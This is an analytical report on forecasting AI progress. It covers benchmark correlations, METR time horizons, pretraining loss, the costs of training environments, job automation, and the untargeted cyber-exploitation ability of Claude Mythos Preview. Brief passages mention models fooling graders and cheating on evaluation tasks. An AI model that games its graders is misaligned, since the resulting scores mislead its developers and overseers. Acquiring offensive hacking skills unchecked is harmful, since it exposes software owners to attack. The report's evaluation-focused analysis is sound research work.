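More recent models still differ by field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics. Its gaps with Fable 5.1 are small compared with the 36 points that separate it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had since taken the overall record with 174.

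### Why correlation does not show transfer

Epoch describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

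The contingent world could produce such high correlations if some developers spend more than others on every skill. Suppose three developers spend £1 million, £2 million and £3 million respectively on each of mathematics, coding and office work, and each skill improves only with the money spent on it. The biggest spender's model ranks first on every benchmark and the smallest spender's ranks last. Every pair of benchmarks then has a perfect rank correlation, and a factor analysis yields one general dimension, even though training on one skill has not improved any other.

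Time, like money, raises the correlation between benchmarks. Newer models are better at almost everything, so any two benchmarks that span several years will rank most models in the same order. Epoch acknowledges that this inflates some of its correlations. One of its data sets runs from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would score the newer model higher.

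Developers' spending on specialised environments looks like better evidence for the contingent world than the Claudiness component does. But Epoch points out that developers might spend this money even if RL generalizes very well. Greenblatt made a similar argument against Patel.

The two worlds imply different forecasts of where progress will stop. In the deep world, models also improve at tasks no developer has thought about. In the contingent world, as Epoch puts it, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". Progress there could still look very general for as long as developers have the money, data and computing power to sustain it.

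### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. It describes the difficulty of the work and not how long the model spends on it. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures:

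odds of success = e^(β × log₂(horizon ÷ task length))

The slope β averages about 0.6 on METR's own tasks, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on about 80% of 12-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

METR first used the time-horizon measure on software and research tasks. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other kinds of work, using published scores on nine benchmarks.

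| Kind of task | Horizon in the 2025 study | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld and WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful, since longer videos were hardly more difficult | Not estimated |

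Models could handle programming tasks that take people about an hour, but only a minute or so of work that required clicking. A single general ability would not easily explain that gap. It may have been partly due to one weak skill, since OSWorld's developers attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR notes, however, that this might not explain the poor results on WebArena.

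Many of these figures are rough. Several benchmarks had no human timings, so METR estimated the task lengths, and where only an overall score was available, it assumed β was 0.6.

Growth on METR's own tasks has since sped up. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a January 2026 update, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR was already running out of hard tasks by then. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

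The measure has drawn much criticism. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Since METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, a developer who trained on a few similar problems could have noticeably moved the curve.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

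The growth rate of METR’s time horizons is less sensitive to errors in the human timings than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for these errors changed doubling times by less than 10%. A consistent error in the timings could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the growth rate was measured on software tasks, which developers have strong reasons to train for, so it may not apply to other kinds of work.

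METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

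### Growth where developers train less

METR's 2025 study found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. This is weaker evidence for general ability than it sounds, because the study provides little evidence about neglected domains. METR warns that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on with RL. The benchmarks barely cover management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

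Computer use was the best candidate for a domain that developers had neglected in training, and it improved at about the same rate as the others from a much lower level. OSWorld scores have since reached about the human level, but developers trained heavily on computer use in the meantime, so the later gains don't show how a neglected domain improves. Self-driving doesn't show this either, because Tesla's system is built separately for driving, and its slow progress reflects the difficulty of driving more than a lack of training.

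Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides a better test. Epoch fitted eight kinds of trend to four measures of progress and compared how well each trend predicted the following six months. Three of the measures had accelerated: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models described all three best, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast.

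The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on it remained linear. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their RL at such a restricted set-up, whereas the other three measures rely on mathematics and programming, which developers have targeted and software can grade.

In terms of the equation, general ability may have kept rising at its old pace while task-specific training caused the acceleration. WeirdML also has substantial weight in Epoch's general component. A benchmark can rank models much as the others do and still show a different rate of progress.

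However, the WeirdML series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have failed to show up in it. WeirdML is also a programming benchmark, so its subject is familiar even though its set-up is unusual.

The timing of each company's acceleration provides a little more evidence. In late 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began gaining ECI points about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, perhaps when it scaled up RL for reasoning. If so, RL caused the acceleration, but it could have either raised general ability or improved the skills that most of the index measures.

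Capabilities probably improve more slowly where developers train less, though there is little evidence for this. METR's results on judgement tasks also suggest it, but they measure how good models are now, not how fast they are improving. To estimate the rate of improvement, a forecaster would need results on the same judgement tasks from several generations of models.

### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

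Since developers can train on whatever a benchmark tests, some researchers prefer a measure taken before that training begins. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(sum of log P(token | the tokens before it)) ÷ number of tokens

Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of choices. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that training better predictors drives most of AI progress and that other methods mainly harness the resulting intelligence. This is close to the pretraining view.

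Pachocki published the loss (log-perplexity) of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The faster fall could be an early sign of a large rise in general ability.

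*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a less dramatic explanation. gw thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly a company catching up, and extending it far into the future would be a mistake.

The capability measures have no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long output, and that using it better can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes.

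Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki in December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as the basis for a limit on AI development, because developers could game it and a limit would push them towards more RL. He also objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable, which matters most to forecasters. Large-scale RL produced big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss.

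A forecast based on loss alone would have missed most of the progress OpenAI's models made between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that loss hardly differed between those two models, which were released almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

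A forecaster can't tell from the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 how much of the improvement was general, because capability indices draw heavily on mathematics and programming.

Loss can also reflect task-specific training. OpenAI measured it on code, and a model pretrained on more code would predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares models trained on different collections of text by their benchmark scores, because comparing their loss on one fixed sample would be unfair for the same reason. OpenAI's figures are also not directly comparable with Anthropic's, which come from different data.

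Loss is most useful alongside a benchmark the developer did not target. If both improve, better pretraining has probably raised general ability. If only the benchmark improves, the more likely cause is later training that generalized beyond the tasks it targeted.

### Checks on a reported gain

A forecaster can most easily check whether the benchmark came out after the developer trained the model. If it did, the developer can't have copied its questions or built environments around it. The coding model trained by Mehta's team passed this check. But a new benchmark may contain old kinds of work. It also stops being new once developers can train the next model on it, so the most informative scores are often those that existing models get in the first weeks after its release.

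A forecaster can also check whether a gain persists in a different harness. Before measuring a time horizon, METR tries out harnesses on a small set of tasks, chooses one that suits the model, and then runs the real test on a separate, larger set. This gives each model a fair chance without tuning the harness to the test, but it doesn't show how much the model depends on familiar tools. For that, a forecaster should also look for a score from a harness the developer is unlikely to have used. All the models being compared need to be tested in that harness, because a lower score may only mean that the harness is worse.

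Private tasks protect against leaked answers. METR keeps some of its tasks private and, when it tests open models on them, uses only hosting companies that retain no data. Reviewers also look for attempts that got a high score by cheating. But private tasks can closely resemble public ones, so developers can still target a benchmark whose tasks are secret.

Models have had much less impressive results on companies' everyday work, which is also private. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from models' ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Training on benchmark-like tasks could explain some of this gap, but so could errors in converting ECI scores into horizons. Real work is also messier, and METR has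 found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

A forecaster can combine these checks with the equation. Suppose the office model's 12-point gain shrinks to 8 points on new private office tasks, and to 7 when those tasks also use an unfamiliar harness. Then 5 of the 12 points depended on the original test or its software. The other 7 reflect real skill at office work, but the crop-planning result suggests that only about 3 of them would carry over to work the model wasn't trained to do.

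## Forecasting the automation of work

To automate a job, a developer has to make a model good enough at everything the job involves. How much of that needs direct training depends strongly on how well training on some tasks transfers to others, as simple arithmetic shows.

### A job as a list of skills

Suppose a job needs 50 skills, and the starting model succeeds at 20% of the tasks that call for each one. Direct training adds 50 points, which takes a trained skill to 70%. Every other skill improves by the transfer ratio times that gain:

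untrained skill = starting score + transfer ratio × trained gain

The larger model that Xi and colleagues trained in single text environments had an average ratio of 0.08. The office model trained by Mehta and colleagues had a ratio of 0.31. After the developer has trained one skill, each untrained skill therefore stands at

ratio of 0.08: 20 + 0.08 × 50 = 24%

ratio of 0.31: 20 + 0.31 × 50 = 35.5%

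If an agent is worth using on a skill once it succeeds 60% of the time, with a person checking its work, then at either ratio the developer has one usable skill and 49 unusable ones. The 60% threshold is arbitrary, and many jobs would need a much higher one. The forecast depends on how the agent's success rates on those 49 skills change when the developer trains a second skill and a third.

The gains from training different skills might overlap completely. If only the habit of checking whether the last action worked carries over from each skill, a model can learn that only once, and the untrained skills stay at 24% or 35.5%. The gains might instead add in full, so that each newly trained skill lifts the rest by another 4 or 15.5 points. Between these extremes, each trained skill might close 8% or 31% of the remaining gap to 70%. The table shows how many skills the developer would have to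 train before all 50 reach 60%.

| How gains from different skills combine | Ratio of 0.08 | Ratio of 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| They overlap completely | 50 | 50 |
| Each closes the same share of the remaining distance | 20 | 5 |
| They add in full | 10 | 3 |

A job with 500 skills needs ten times as much training as a job with 50 if the gains overlap completely, but no more training if they accumulate in either of the other ways. The forecast therefore depends more on whether gains accumulate than on the size of the ratio.

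Experiments so far suggest that the gains from training in different environments overlap a good deal, at least in small models. Xi and colleagues found that training in a second environment raised the average gain in other environments by only 0.4 points, whereas the gain would have roughly doubled if the two environments' effects had fully added together. Experiments with many more environments gave mixed results.

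The 0.31 also overstates the effect of training a single skill, because it came from training on 27 categories of office work together. If each category had closed the same share of the remaining distance, that share would have been about 1.4%, and bringing an untrained skill up to 60% would take nearly 120 categories. Training the job's own 50 skills would be quicker. But the 120 categories would also help with other jobs, so a developer who wants to automate many jobs might still prefer them.

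Jobs also combine skills. Suppose a task requires a trained skill and then an untrained one, and success at each is independent. The agent completes the task 17% of the time at the lower ratio (0.70 × 0.24) and 25% at the higher ratio, compared with 49% if the developer had trained both skills. A person can still do the untrained part and leave the rest to the agent, so early automation should mostly take over parts of jobs.

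SemiAnalysis reached a similar view in January 2026 from GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations. Experts judged the best model's work as good as a specialist's or better 71% of the time. Yet OpenAI found that the main benefit was helping specialists finish their work faster and more cheaply. SemiAnalysis expected fuller automation of short, repetitive jobs such as call-centre work, which presumably require fewer skills.

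### What it costs to train a skill

The price of a skill depends on a mostly secretive industry. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, questioned 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build environments. Most of the prices they heard for a single task (a prompt and a grader) were between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software task might cost $20,000, but that was rare. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack might cost $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks.

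Using a task costs money as well. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, uses 500,000 tokens per attempt and pays $15 per million tokens:

64 × 0.5 million tokens × $15 per million = $480

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total cost is $2,400, which is more than the price of most tasks. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has a financial interest in this argument. A developer running its own model may also pay less than $15 per million tokens.

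These prices allow a rough estimate for one office skill that needs a $300,000 replica and 500 tasks at $1,000 each:

$300,000 + 500 × $1,000 + 500 × $2,400 = $2 million

Training each skill would cost about $2 million, so training five would cost about $10 million and training all 50 would cost about $100 million. If a skill takes up 5% of the time of workers paid $100,000 a year, automating it saves $5,000 per worker each year, so training it pays for itself within a year if 400 people do that work. Training would never pay for itself on a task that only a handful of people do, such as preparing slides in one particular laboratory.

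Money doesn't seem to be the main constraint for the largest developers. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $800,000 a skill before computing costs, $1 billion would pay for 1,250 skills. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026 was about $19 billion. Developers can also reuse the environments they buy. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI has bought hundreds of replica websites and reuses them to train later models.

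Quality is harder to achieve. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about graders that a model can fool, and closing the loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Several called quality control the bottleneck. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to manage them and make sure they aren't using a language model to write the tasks. One founder said only this difficulty kept the company from earning more.

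Software is partly an exception because programmers leave behind records that include tests. SemiAnalysis describes a public project, SWE-rebench, that automatically turned 450,000 proposed code changes into 21,336 usable tasks. That is still a lot of tasks, even though fewer than 5% of the changes survived the filtering. No comparable archive exists of expense reports with tests. Some companies also keep agents off their live websites. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over its shopping agent.

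Developers' choices about which training tasks to buy are weak evidence about transfer. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. A researcher at a newer developer wanted tasks that draw on common skills. Buyers would hardly care about transfer or common skills if training on a task improved performance only on that task.

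Even a low transfer ratio could make direct training on a new skill possible. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at a new task at least 2–3% of the time before starting RL, since it learns nothing if every attempt fails. If training on another skill raised a success rate from zero by the 4 points in the example, the model would still be useless to an employer for that skill, but it would succeed often enough for RL to improve it.

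### Three forecasts

On the narrow view, automation proceeds as fast as developers can buy or build good training environments. It should first reach skills that many employers need and skills that a program can grade. Most jobs would lose some tasks early and keep the rest for years. Automating skills specific to one employer would have to wait until models can learn on the job, as Patel argued. Progress would be steady as long as spending and quality control kept up. It need not be slow, particularly if AI systems learn to build good environments themselves.

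The variety view predicts a long wait followed by a faster rise. In the example with a ratio of 0.31 and gains that close a constant share of the distance, the untrained skills rise smoothly as the developer trains one skill after another:

35.5%, 46.2%, 53.6%, 58.7%, 62.2%

An employer with a 60% threshold would find four usable skills after the fourth round of training and all 50 after the fifth. In practice, the jump would be more gradual because skills start from different levels and employers have different thresholds. But counting only usable skills would still give almost no warning of it, so it would be better to track the scores of untrained skills.

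On the pretraining view, the starting score matters most. Suppose a new base model starts at 45% on every skill instead of 20%, and training one skill still lifts the others by 15.5 points. The other skills then reach 60.5%, so a single round of training makes the model usable for the whole job. Automation would then advance in steps, with each new generation of base models, and buying more environments between generations would help less and less. A developer with a better base model could overtake one with more environments.

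These forecasts differ most on work that no developer has trained models to do. But if scores on such work rise, outsiders can rarely tell whether the variety view or the pretraining view is right, because they rarely know whether the developer trained on a wider range of tasks or changed its base model.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

Some of the best data on agents doing real work comes from AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures, with task length defined as the estimated time a person would need.

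| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. The rate on the longer tasks rose by almost as many percentage points from a lower base, so it grew by a factor of 2.7.

OpenAI warned that these figures don't isolate changes in the agents' ability, because researchers may have changed what they assign. Once researchers learn which tasks an agent does badly, they may stop assigning them, which would raise the success rate even if the agent hadn't changed. They may also assign harder tasks as they come to trust the agent, which would lower the rate.

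Success varied even more by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models. This gap doesn't imply that skill at the first barely transfers to the second, as two hypothetical histories show.

| | Monitoring, before | Monitoring, after | Serving code, before | Serving code, after |
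|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on monitoring alone | 20% | 79% | 20% | 25% |
| Training on other work | 65% | 79% | 11% | 25% |

In the top row, training on monitoring raised the success rate by 59 points on monitoring and 5 points on serving code, a transfer ratio of 0.08. In the bottom row, training on other work raised both rates by 14 points, which is broad transfer. Both rows end at the success rates OpenAI published, 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. Those rates alone can't give a transfer ratio, because the ratio compares gains. Estimating transfer would also require each success rate before a particular round of training and a list of what that round included, which OpenAI has not published.

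The gap has several possible explanations besides poor transfer. Code that serves models has to be fast as well as correct, and it may be harder for people to write too. Pretraining data may have included fewer good examples of it. Developers may also have trained their models more on monitoring.

This unevenness makes an average a poor basis for forecasting a particular job. An engineer who read that agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, and then assigned them serving code, would probably be disappointed. Success rates can also differ between kinds of work in the same field, which is a problem for any forecast that assumes whole occupations will be automated at once.

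According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI sorted agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating findings. Use of agents grew between January and August, but researchers still rarely used them for high-level planning. This could mean that agents plan badly or that researchers prefer to do the planning themselves. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI maintains people are still central to AI development.

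Agents can be valuable even if they don't finish most of the tasks people give them. EconoTimes reports that, when asked a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents. At list prices, the median researcher's use of agents cost $2,400 a day in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI probably pays less than list prices, but an outside employer would have to pay them, and few office jobs cost that much a year.

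AI research is also an unusually favourable case, because developers have strong reasons to train for it and know the work well enough to build training environments. Results are less impressive on other companies' ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test in which Kelly Hong gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and Astra lead Epoch's capability index, so a high general score did not ensure acceptable work at one small research organisation.

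### Faster progress on well-specified tasks

If AI systems speed up AI research, the forecast dates for automating work all move earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this is happening. METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

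METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

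The restriction to well-specified tasks matters a great deal for forecasting job automation. A program can grade these tasks, so developers can most easily train models on them. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the finding applies to more complex work.

The job example gives a sense of how far it might. Suppose that better pretraining adds 5 points a year to every skill and direct training adds another 10 to the trained ones. Trained skills then gain 15 points a year. Now let better training methods double that to 30, by raising training's share from 10 points to 25. The untrained skills speed up by less:

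ratio of 0.31: from 5 + 3.1 = 8.1 points a year to 5 + 7.75 = 12.75, or 1.6 times as fast

ratio of 0.08: from 5 + 0.8 = 5.8 points a year to 5 + 2.0 = 7.0, or 1.2 times as fast

If better pretraining had caused the whole acceleration, progress on the untrained skills would have sped up more than progress on the trained ones, because it depends more on pretraining. A doubling on well-specified tasks could therefore accompany very different rates of progress on other tasks, and a forecaster can't tell from METR's figure which rate to expect.

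METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This makes the narrow view's forecast less reassuring, because models that improve only at programming and well-defined research could still help their developers find better training methods or build environments faster. Each new skill would still need its own training, but that training would become cheaper.

The parts of research that AI does badly will limit this effect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa's economic models still all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves, if the new code is as good and as concise as the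 old. Others at METR disagree with those assumptions.

### Abilities nobody trained for

Broad transfer would improve harmful skills along with useful ones. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access to it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as a general-purpose model that was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". On CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, it scored 83.1%, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

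*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model's hacking skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, and that Anthropic did not train it on security tasks. This is probably the most consequential reported case of a model becoming good at something its developer did not target.

Models' skill at hacking is weaker evidence of far transfer than it first appears, because hacking is closely related to programming, the skill developers train models on most. Someone who repairs software has to find the flaw, work out what triggers it and test the result, and an attacker does much the same before exploiting the flaw. Thorndike would therefore have expected practice at programming to help with hacking. Pretraining text also contains many descriptions of past attacks.

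It is also unclear from this case which part of the training was responsible. Anthropic's system card describes "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks", so the model improved at much more than security. Better pretraining and broad transfer from coding could explain that equally well. Telling them apart would require testing a copy of the same base model without the coding training, and Anthropic has not published results from one.

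Outside tests found a real but uneven advance. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises (self-contained hacking puzzles) and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. It called the model a step up in a field where performance was already rising fast. Epoch AI also distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them, and judged the model a major advance in exploiting them.

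An improvement spread over many steps could produce this pattern. If an attack has five independent steps, raising the success rate of each step from 50% to 80% raises the success rate of the whole attack from 3% to 33%. A tester who measured only whole attacks would have seen a dangerous ability appear rather suddenly, while tests of the separate steps would have given some warning.

Mythos Preview shows that developers cannot safely rely on the list of training environments to predict or prevent dangerous abilities closely related to heavily trained skills, as they largely could if transfer were always narrow. They need to test for such abilities during training as well as before release, whether or not they trained for them. Leaving out hacking exercises would not have prevented the model's hacking ability, because by Anthropic's account its training included none, and leaving out the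 programming would have removed the model's most valuable skill.

If hacking ability comes with good programming, any developer that catches up in programming will probably acquire it, including one that has given no thought to security. Logan Graham of Anthropic expected other companies to release models with similar abilities within 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By June, Epoch AI was already discussing the argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks.
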